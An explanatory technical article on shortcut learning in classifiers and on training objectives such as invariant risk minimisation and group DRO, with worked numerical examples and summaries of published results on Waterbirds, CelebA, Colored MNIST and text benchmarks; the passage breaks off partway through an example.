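# Training objectives that penalise shortcuts or reward explanations: methods and evidence

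## What a shortcut is and why ordinary training learns it

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the word "cow" to a photograph. Engineers build one by collecting labelled examples and adjusting a model, usually a neural network, until it labels most of them correctly. The classifier tends to work on inputs that resemble the examples but can fail badly on others, because many rules fit the same data and some rely on accidents of how the examples were collected. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training data by using a feature whose link to the label does not hold elsewhere. Researchers have proposed many changes to the training objective (the quantity that training minimises) to steer models away from shortcuts. Some penalise the model for using the wrong feature, and others reward it for matching a human explanation.

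The standard example comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is the *spurious feature*, the input feature that the shortcut uses. The animal's shape is the *intended feature*, the one the task's designer meant the network to use. The beach pictures introduce a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

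Real networks fail in much the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from across the field, including a network that labelled an empty green hillside "herd of grazing sheep". Another model, which detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease.

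### A worked example

An invented data set has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of each animal on its usual background. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, here the background, so there are four groups. We can compare a rule that uses only the background with one that uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background.

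| Pictures | Number | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All training pictures | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| New pictures, backgrounds at random | any | 50% | 90% |
| New pictures, backgrounds reversed (5% usual) | any | 5% | 90% |

Ordinary training goes by the name of *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). It picks the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the pooled training data,

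$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where x is an input, y its label, and ℓ a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If ℓ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the background rule has an average loss of 0.05 and the shape rule 0.10, so ERM selects the background rule. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%, but that number appears nowhere in the formula.

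If the shape rule's mistakes are spread evenly across backgrounds, the two rules disagree on about 140 pictures, and the background rule is right on 95 of them. Even a model given both features is therefore most accurate when it follows the background every time.

A test set drawn at random from the same collection would not expose the problem either, because the background rule would score 95% there too. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a toy dataset in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit such data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (moons are smaller). A simple fully connected network learned location, did well on new images of the same kind, and fell to chance accuracy when the objects' positions changed.

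### Three origins of a spurious correlation

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) use a single causal diagram to show the three ways a 95% correlation between animal and background can arise.

*The label generates the feature.* Cows eat grass, so farmers keep them on it, and the animal brings the background with it. Arjovsky and colleagues give a numerical version, in which a cause X₁ produces the label Y and the label produces a further feature X₂:

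$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise of variance } \sigma^2, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise of variance } 1,$$

with X₁ itself of variance σ². A least-squares fit on both features gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ²+1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ²+1). At σ² = 10 that is 0.09 for the cause and 0.91 for the effect. The effect is simply the less noisy guide to the label, and it stays so until something changes the way X₂ comes about.

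*A common cause can produce both the shortcut feature and the label.* A dry climate favours camels and produces sandy ground, though neither causes the other. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from product reviews. If book reviewers are more positive than clothing reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes, positive wording will predict helpfulness without contributing to it.

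*The data were selected on both the label and the shortcut feature.* A picture library may keep photos of cows on grass and discard photos of cows on beaches. Veitch and colleagues imagine a film dataset that contains only titles with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the score within the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

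The distinction matters in practice because the intended feature satisfies a different statistical condition for each origin, so a penalty suited to one origin can be wrong for another. Kaur and colleagues show that data from several sources can sometimes reveal the origin, but only if every relevant attribute is recorded, all the correlated attributes arose in the same way, and the intended features do not themselves vary with the source. If that last condition fails, a person has to specify the origin. Calling a correlation "spurious" also involves a judgement. Veitch and colleagues note that using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in one application and a fault in another.

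### Simplicity bias

In the worked example, the model learns the shortcut because it is more accurate on average. Networks also learn shortcuts that are no more accurate. *Simplicity bias* is their tendency to learn the easier of two predictive features first and, in some experiments, to learn only that feature.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which a feature counts as easier if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as well as the feature allows. Their simple feature needed one piece. Their complex features, where the two classes alternate in five bands, needed four. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training, the team scrambled one set of features at a time. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had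 no effect, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. The networks could learn the complex features, and reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple one was removed.

An image version gave the same result. Each picture stacked a handwritten digit (zero or one) on top of a photograph (car or truck), and each digit always appeared with the same kind of vehicle. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to use. Another variant is more relevant to the choice of objective. The simple feature was right only 95% of the time, while the complex features were always right, yet networks still used only the simple one and stopped at about 95% test accuracy. The shortcut was worse even by the standard of ERM, so the fault lay in how training searches for a solution. Trying different learning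 rates and other settings did not remove the problem.

These datasets are constructed, which Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a "feature". It is therefore less certain how extreme the bias is on natural photographs. Evidence from August 2026 suggests it is more graded there. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues studied traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in an image and that people mostly cannot see. They recompressed the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied the strength of this correlation. The stronger it was, the more the networks' answers depended on the compression. Accuracy on the original test images barely changed at weak correlations and fell at strong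 ones.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) summarise the usual account of the mechanism in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. Once a network fits the majority examples confidently using the spurious feature, the loss on them flattens, leaving little gradient, the signal that drives learning, to build up the intended feature. The network then overfits to the remaining minority examples. In the cow example, the network fits 950 pictures early and, if it is large, can memorise the other 50.

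### What the data alone cannot settle

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled inputs and labels do not in general contain enough information to identify which feature is spurious. Its example uses two yes/no features of a coloured digit, shape and colour. In the pooled data, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Exactly the same pooled data could arise in two ways. Shape could be stable at 75% while colour agrees 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, or colour could be stable at 85% while shape agrees 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

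Lin and colleagues then trained networks on both versions and tested them with the spurious feature agreeing with the label only 10% of the time. ERM relied on colour in both cases, so it scored 14.5% when colour was spurious and 80.1% when shape was. A method that guesses at the hidden halves scored 67.2% and 17.8% respectively.

So something has to come from outside the input-label pairs. The methods proposed so far draw mainly on four kinds of information:

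- *Environments* are parts of the data that people collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one country. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, the variation itself gives the background away. Invariant risk minimisation uses this by training for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the routine practice of shuffling data before training destroys exactly this information.
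- *Group labels* record the value of the spurious feature for each example. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) uses them to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average. On the 1,000 pictures that criterion selects the shape rule.
- *A causal graph* is an analyst's statement of which variables influence which, and it implies independences that a penalty can enforce.
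- *Rationales* are human statements of the right evidence, given as marked pixels or words or as a sentence.

The design of the model can sometimes rule out a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which treats all positions in an image alike, could not have learned the location shortcut in their toy dataset. But choosing that design also means making an assumption about the task, in this case that location doesn't matter.

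### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

The most direct way to measure a model's reliance on a feature is to break the feature's correlation with the label and test accuracy. Shah and colleagues replace the feature in each input with a random value independent of the label. If accuracy falls to chance, the model depends entirely on the feature, and if accuracy doesn't change, the model ignores it. Reversing the correlation is a sharper test. A model that uses only the background and a model that has learned nothing both score 50% with random backgrounds, but with reversed backgrounds the first scores 5% and the second still scores 50%.

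Worst-group accuracy requires only test data with group labels, not edited images, which is probably why it is so common. But it isolates reliance on a shortcut less well, because a model may also do badly on a group that is rare or whose images are hard. The estimate is also noisy when the group is small.

Another check is to test a model on inputs that contain only the cue. If the animals were cut out of the 1,000 pictures, a model using the background rule would still score 95%, while one using the shape rule would have to guess. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend measuring how well a baseline model does without the intended features, for example by having it answer questions about a film it hasn't seen. A high baseline score shows that the dataset permits a shortcut, but not that any other model uses it.

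When a cue can't be cut out of an image, Stojnić and colleagues measure how much it interferes by the difference in accuracy between two conditions. The test image shares its compression setting with reference images of its own class in one condition and with those of the wrong classes in the other.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two image datasets recur throughout this literature, both in the form that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gave them.

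*Waterbirds* is an artificial dataset made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds, and the spurious feature is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background. The training set has 4,795 pictures, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, and the reported average accuracy weights the groups by their training proportions.

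*CelebA* consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender, since few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. This correlation occurs naturally in the data, and the test set keeps the official split.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on each with ERM until it fitted the training data almost perfectly. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, and worst-group accuracy was 60.0% and 41.1%. After a single pass through the Waterbirds data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what a pure background rule would score. Waterbirds are also the rarer class, at roughly 1,100 pictures, which lowers worst-group accuracy too. The ERM baseline therefore depends a good deal on how long training runs. It also depends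 on the starting point. Sagawa and colleagues began with networks already trained on other images, whereas Li and colleagues, training from scratch in 2025, found worst-group accuracies of 32.2% on Waterbirds and 50.5% on CelebA, against averages of 88.8% and 92.4%.

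## Invariant risk minimisation, step by step

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data split into environments, but nobody has to name the spurious feature. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers had used it to look for causes.

### Invariant causal prediction

Suppose we want to predict a quantity Y from several measured variables, some of which cause it directly. An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable is produced, as when an experimenter switches off a gene. If the intervention acts on a variable other than Y, the mechanism that produces Y doesn't change, and neither does the distribution of Y given all its direct causes. The distribution of Y given one of its effects, or given only some of its causes, may change. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) search for sets of variables whose predictions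 of Y stay the same across environments, and treat that stability as evidence of causation.

Their main version is linear. It assumes that some set of variables S\* satisfies, in every environment e,

$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e, \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*},$$

where γ\* is non-zero only for the variables in S\*, and the noise ε has the same distribution everywhere. The direct causes of Y form such a set in a linear causal model without feedback loops, provided no intervention acts on Y itself. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables the interventions changed. The procedure has three steps:

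1. For every subset of the variables, regress Y on the subset and test whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors agree across environments.
2. Keep each subset that passes.
3. Report only the variables that appear in all the subsets kept.

One of their examples uses data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of the gene YMR321C varies more when experimenters knock out other genes than when they don't, so the empty set fails the test. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the set containing that gene passes.

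If the test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most α, everything the procedure reports belongs to S\* with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the output is the intersection of the sets that pass the test, so it contains no variable outside S\* whenever S\* itself passes. The drawback is that the output may be empty. With a single environment it always is, up to errors of the test, because the empty set then passes.

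Searching for an invariant set of variables can also take too much computation. Twenty variables have more than a million subsets, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relationships. Unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false, no algorithm can settle every such case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables.

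Selecting pixels would be the wrong approach for images even if it were fast, because a single pixel isn't a plausible cause of the label "cow".

### The IRM problem

Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the choice of a subset with a learned representation. They split the model into a function Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Writing R^e for the average loss, or *risk*, in environment e, the IRM problem is

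$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The sum rewards accuracy. The constraint requires the same classifier w to be optimal on those features in each environment separately. For the usual loss functions, this means that among inputs that Φ maps to the same value, the expected label must be the same in every environment.

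In the example of cows photographed in two countries, the background fails this condition because grass is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in the other. The animal's shape meets the condition if it is equally informative in both.

The condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, which also requires the errors to have the same distribution in every environment. The difference matters in Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues, the cause-and-effect model from the previous section. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance σ², written here as s, and the training environments have s = 10 and s = 20.

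In the regression on both variables, the weight on X₂, s/(s+1), is 0.909 in one environment and 0.952 in the other. In a regression on X₂ alone, it is 0.952 and 0.976. Only the regression on X₁ alone has the same coefficient, 1, in both environments. But its errors have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the test of Peters and colleagues would reject X₁, the true cause. The errors from X₂ alone have variances of 0.95 and 0.98, and with a small sample the test might well accept X₂ instead. The procedure's guarantee does not cover this case because the noise in Y changes between environments, a change that IRM allows.

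### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

The IRM problem is hard to solve directly because each candidate Φ requires a separate search for the best classifier in every environment. The natural remedy is to replace the constraint with a penalty for violating it. But it is hard to find a penalty that leads gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains neural networks, to the right answer.

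An obvious candidate is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. In Example 1, let the features be X₁ and c·X₂, and let w put weight 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The number c controls how much of X₂ the representation retains, and the invariant answer is c = 0. For any other c, a least-squares fit compensates for the shrunken feature by enlarging its weight, and the squared distance becomes

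$$\left(\frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

This grows without limit as c approaches zero, but drops to zero at c = 0. It falls smoothly as c grows, towards 0.83 when s = 10. (Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as falling to zero, but it slopes downwards either way.) Gradient descent would therefore increase c and move away from the answer.

The trouble comes from the matrix inverse in the least-squares formula. Multiplying it out leaves the equations that an optimal w must satisfy, and the penalty can measure how badly w violates them:

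$$\left\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]\,\right\|^2.$$

This is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example, it equals c²s², a smooth bowl with its minimum at c = 0.

One loophole remains. If we halve every feature and double w, the predictions don't change, but the penalty falls to a quarter. Training could repeat this indefinitely and remove the penalty without learning anything. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. Nothing is lost, because Φ can absorb whatever w would have done. For linear models they prove that w can even be the single number 1.0, in which case Φ outputs the prediction itself. The resulting practical objective is IRMv1:

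$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The factor w is a dummy that training never changes. The gradient with respect to w measures how the risk in environment e would change if we multiplied all the model's outputs by a number slightly above 1. A positive gradient means the outputs are too large for that environment, and a negative one means they are too small. The penalty is zero only if no small rescaling would lower the risk in any environment. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy, and λ = 0 gives ERM (up to how the environments are weighted).

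The test takes little computation, but it checks only whether rescaling would improve the classifier. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) describes the fixed classifier as only "approximately locally optimal" in each environment. A nonlinear model may pass the test while some other adjustment would still help in one environment and hurt in another. A model that always outputs zero also incurs no penalty, so only the accuracy term excludes it. Later theoretical work has used gaps of this kind to construct cases where IRM fails.

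Training normally estimates the gradient in the penalty from small random batches, and squaring this noisy estimate makes the penalty too large on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two separate batches of the same environment, which gives the right value on average.

### What the penalty costs in Example 1

Because the pooled data behave like a single environment with s = 15, ERM learns the predictor 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂. The table compares it with two predictors whose penalty is zero, using squared error as the loss.

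| Predictor | Risk, s = 10 | Risk, s = 20 | Gradient, s = 10 | Gradient, s = 20 | Total penalty before λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.0625·X₁ + 0.9375·X₂ | 0.918 | 0.957 | +0.586 | −0.586 | 0.687 |
| Cause only: X₁ | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always zero | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ERM predictor's outputs are slightly too large where s = 10 and slightly too small where s = 20. The best corrective multipliers are 0.985 and 1.008 respectively, and each would reduce the risk by less than half a percent. The training data therefore provides only weak evidence against X₂, so λ has to be very large for the penalty to have much effect.

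The objective is 1.875 + 0.687λ for the ERM predictor and 30 for the X₁ predictor, so the X₁ predictor has the lower value only when λ exceeds about 41. Choosing it makes the errors 11 times larger in one training environment and 21 times larger in the other.

Even at λ = 41, training with IRMv1 does not produce a predictor that uses X₁ alone, because it can reach predictors that the table doesn't list. The minimum is close to 0.61·X₁ + 0.58·X₂, with risks of about 2.5 and 4.6. The weight on X₂ approaches zero only as λ goes to infinity. For large λ, it is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of λ, so reducing it tenfold requires a λ a thousand times larger. At λ = 10,000, it is still above 0.1.

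Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to X₂ later. Suppose s stays at 10 and the noise in X₂ rises from variance 1 to variance 100, perhaps because a sensor has deteriorated. The ERM predictor's risk rises from 0.9 to about 88, while the risk of the predictor that uses only X₁ stays at 10. The two risks are equal at a noise variance of about 11, so ERM is the better choice if the noise stays below that level. Gu and colleagues make the same point with cows and camels. Ignoring the background is best if the usual backgrounds disappear entirely, but it reduces accuracy wherever more than half the animals still stand on them.

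### Why worst-case training over environments fails here

Another way to use environments is to minimise the largest of their risks, possibly after subtracting a baseline for each environment's noise. Proposition 2 of Arjovsky and colleagues shows why this does not find the invariant predictor. Under standard regularity conditions, any solution is also a stationary point of some non-negative weighted average of the environments' risks, so worst-case training amounts to ERM on a different mixture of the same data.

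In Example 1, any mixture of the two environments behaves like one environment with s between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ must lie between 0.909 and 0.952. Without baselines, the noisier environment determines the result and the weight is 0.952. The model therefore relies more on the shortcut than it did under ERM, where the weight was 0.9375.

Group DRO can still succeed on the cow pictures of the previous section because its groups are finer than environments. One group holds only cows on sand, and giving such groups more weight can produce a mixture in which the background doesn't predict the label. Reweighting whole environments can't produce such a mixture if the background matches the label in 80% of pictures in one environment and 90% in the other. IRM is meant for this situation, and uses the difference between 80% and 90% to extrapolate to environments where the figure might be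 10%.

A common alternative is to learn features that have the same distribution in every environment. In Example 1, this would wrongly discard X₁, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

### How many environments IRM needs

The main guarantee is Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues, which concerns linear models. It assumes that the label depends linearly on some hidden variables Z₁, with independent noise that averages zero. The model sees only a linear mixture of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, which may correlate with the label in any way, and it must be possible to recover Z₁ from the mixture. Let d be the number of input dimensions, and let r be the rank of the representation, the number of independent features it keeps. A predictor that is invariant in training is then invariant in all environments if there are at least

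$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

training environments and they are sufficiently diverse.

"Sufficiently diverse" has a technical meaning, *linear general position*. Roughly, each environment must impose a restriction on the possible solutions that doesn't already follow from the others combined. Two random halves of one dataset fail because they follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that exact failures have measure zero among all possible sets of covariance matrices. But a real dataset can come so close to failing that a finite sample won't reveal the difference.

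With 1,000 input dimensions and a representation of rank 10, the formula requires 1,090 environments, and few datasets come from that many hospitals or countries. Keeping more independent features lowers the number, to 502 at rank 500.

However, the theorem gives a sufficient condition, and some problems need far fewer environments. In Example 1, the formula gives three environments for a representation of rank 1, but two are enough. The predictors with zero penalty form an ellipse for each environment, and the two ellipses meet only at the predictor that uses X₁ alone and at the zero predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that many practical problems also need fewer environments than the theorem specifies, but they could not prove a counterpart of Theorem 9 for nonlinear models, which include all neural networks.

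### Tests on simulated data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on enlarged versions of Example 1, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. Some versions added hidden common causes or mixed the inputs together so that no single input was a cause. IRMv1 recovered the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction, which is cautious by design, rejected most variables and so made small errors on the effects and large ones on the causes.

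The success does not carry over to other simple problems. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original paper, collected small linear problems and shuffled the spurious features at test time. On a ten-dimensional version of Example 1 with three environments, IRMv1 had an average squared error of 0.20 in the least noisy environment, against 1.62 for ERM and 0.05 for an oracle trained with the spurious features already shuffled. On a simulated cow-and-camel problem, IRMv1 misclassified 42% to 50% of cases, slightly more than ERM, while the oracle made no errors. The intended features in that problem were informative but numerically small, so using them required large weights that are hard to reach by gradient descent.

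In a third problem, the more accurate boundary was unstable and the less accurate one was stable. With three environments, IRMv1 again did no better than ERM. It came close to the best possible result once there was about one more environment than spurious dimensions, which agrees with the theory's emphasis on the number of environments.

Even results on Example 1 depend on its settings. In *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, Xiao and Madhyastha (2021) found that IRMv1 outperformed ERM when the true weights were near 1 but did worse when they were much smaller.

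### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Arjovsky and colleagues turned them into a two-class problem with a built-in shortcut:

1. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1.
2. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so that a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
3. Each digit becomes red or green according to its final label, with errors. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test.

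The design depends on the label noise in step 2, which makes colour a better guide than shape in training. Colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the pooled cases and shape in 75%, so ERM should favour colour.

Colour violates the IRM constraint because the same colour justifies different confidence in the two training environments. The odds that it indicates the right label are 4 to 1 in one environment and 9 to 1 in the other. The odds for shape are always 3 to 1.

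| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images (oracle) | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The ERM network did far worse than guessing at test, as expected if it relied heavily on colour. A rule that used colour alone would have scored 10%. IRMv1 closed most of the gap between ERM and the greyscale oracle with only two environments. It probably still used colour to some extent, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the oracle. Plots of the model's outputs also showed some differences between environments, mostly among its most confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples at those extremes to estimate the differences well.

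The experiment shows that the penalty can work in a nonlinear network, but under very favourable conditions: a single shortcut, a known difference in its strength between environments, and an intended feature that is equally reliable in every environment. IRM has been much less successful on common benchmarks, which are not designed to meet these conditions.

### Text shortcuts under controlled conditions

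Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested shortcuts with all three of the origins described earlier. They added artificial cues to book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, or selected texts so that an existing cue became predictive. They froze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using either ERM or IRMv1. The shortcut was helpful in both training environments, at different strengths, but misleading at test.

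IRMv1 had higher test accuracy than ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut origin, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On ordinary validation data it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The largest gain was on film descriptions with a cue generated by the label, where ERM scored 14.7% at test and IRMv1 72.8%. The origin of the shortcut seemed to matter less than whether its strength varied between environments. Even a small difference in strength often helped, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. With no difference, the environments are statistically identical, so IRMv1 has no variation from which to identify the shortcut.

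Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in a collection of biographies. They resampled the texts so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other. In the test set, gender never matched the stereotype. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRMv1 raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

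The loss of accuracy from a heavy penalty was clearer when the cue had a meaning of its own. In a test with film reviews, the name Morgan Freeman accompanied positive reviews and Adam Sandler negative ones, and the language model may already have associated both names with certain kinds of film. ERM's accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews and 57.4% when the name was misleading. With λ = 100, IRMv1 scored 71.6% and 67.1%, so it was much less sensitive to the name but worse at the original task. With λ = 10, it matched or slightly exceeded ERM's overall test accuracy, 74.5% against 73.9%, but reduced sensitivity to the name by only about a fifth.

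These results are better than most for IRM on text, probably in part because of the set-up. Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments around a shortcut they already knew, and froze the encoder to isolate the effect of the objective. When the whole language model is trained, it has many more ways to satisfy the penalty, including some that do not remove the shortcut.

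## Where the IRM penalty fails and how it has been changed

A model can satisfy the IRM condition in every training environment and still rely on a shortcut, because a combination of spurious features can meet the condition exactly. Other failures occur because the IRMv1 penalty enforces less than the condition requires. Better penalties can fix only this second kind of failure.

### Too few environments

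Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a simple model of classification. A label y is +1 or −1, and it generates two sets of features:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I).$$

The intended features z_c behave the same way in every environment. The spurious features z_e have a centre μ_e and a spread σ_e that change with the environment. The classifier receives only a mixture of the two sets, which keeps all the information in them. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so small samples can't explain the failures they find.

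If the mixture and the model are both linear, the best solution to the IRM problem ignores the spurious features if and only if there are more environments than spurious features (apart from degenerate cases). If the number of environments is equal or smaller, some predictor meets the constraint, uses spurious features, and has a lower risk than any predictor that uses the intended features alone, so solving the IRM problem perfectly would select a shortcut.

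For example, suppose two spurious features, each with noise of variance 1, have centres (1.5, 0.5) in hospital A and (0.5, 1.5) in hospital B. Each feature is more informative in one hospital than the other, but their sum is equally informative in both. A rule based on the sum is right 92.1% of the time in each hospital, while an intended feature with centre 1 and the same noise is right 84.1% of the time. The best classifier using the intended feature and the sum is the same in both hospitals, so it satisfies IRM, and its accuracy is 95.8%. If both spurious correlations then reverse, its accuracy falls to 28.2%. A third training hospital with centres (0.5, 0.5) would have exposed the problem, because the sum is less informative there.

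The threshold is lower than the one in Theorem 9 of Arjovsky and colleagues because it depends on the number of spurious features rather than the number of input dimensions. This is also why two environments were enough for Colored MNIST, which has one spurious feature. But data from five hospitals can rule out at most four independent spurious features, and a medical image may well contain more.

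Rosenfeld and colleagues also asked when a predictor that uses *only* spurious features can satisfy the constraint and outperform one that uses the intended features. In their simulations with unit noise, this was possible until the number of environments reached roughly the number of spurious features minus the number of intended ones. With 100 spurious and 10 intended features, that would be about 90 environments.

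They tested the threshold on simulated data with three intended and six spurious features. The intended features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With fewer than six environments, IRM performed much like ERM and failed badly when the spurious correlations reversed, but with more than six it came close to the best invariant predictor. Even then, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

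### A nonlinear predictor that passes the test

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant on the training data and behaves like ERM elsewhere:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of each training environment's spurious features, and another around its mirror image for the opposite label. Make the balls just large enough to contain almost all the training data.
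2. Inside the balls, use only the intended features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, with the weights that ERM would have learned.

The fraction of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\},$$

where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, p is about 3 in 100 trillion. The IRM penalty shrinks with the square of p, so in practice no training set would reveal that this predictor differs from the invariant one.

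In a new environment whose centre is far from all the training centres, almost every input falls outside the balls. When the noise has variance 1, the theorem requires the new centre to be at least (√ε + δ)√d_e from every training centre. The predictor then matches ERM on all but a fraction q = 2E·exp(−δ²)/(δ√π) of the inputs, where E is the number of training environments. With ten environments and δ = 3, q is below 0.05%. If the spurious correlations have also reversed strongly enough, and the ERM weights worked reasonably well in every training environment, the predictor's error rate in the new environment exceeds 97.5% minus q.

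The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent finds it. A network would have to learn where its training data lie and behave differently outside that region. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the objective will often favour this predictor, because ERM's weights have a lower risk on the few inputs outside the balls. But that advantage is as tiny as the fraction p, so the penalty doesn't settle which predictor is learned. That probably depends on the network's design and the optimiser. More environments help only if they roughly cover the conditions the model will meet, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM or worst-case training should then do just as well.

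### A zero penalty without invariance

The predictor with the balls nearly satisfies the full IRM condition. IRMv1's rescaling test is less strict than that condition, which is a further weakness. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives small discrete examples in which IRMv1 and the full IRM problem have different solutions.

In one example, two features each equal +1 or −1, like the label. X₁ agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. X₂ agrees with it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. With squared error, the solution to the full IRM problem is 0.8·X₁, which has a risk of 0.36 in every environment.

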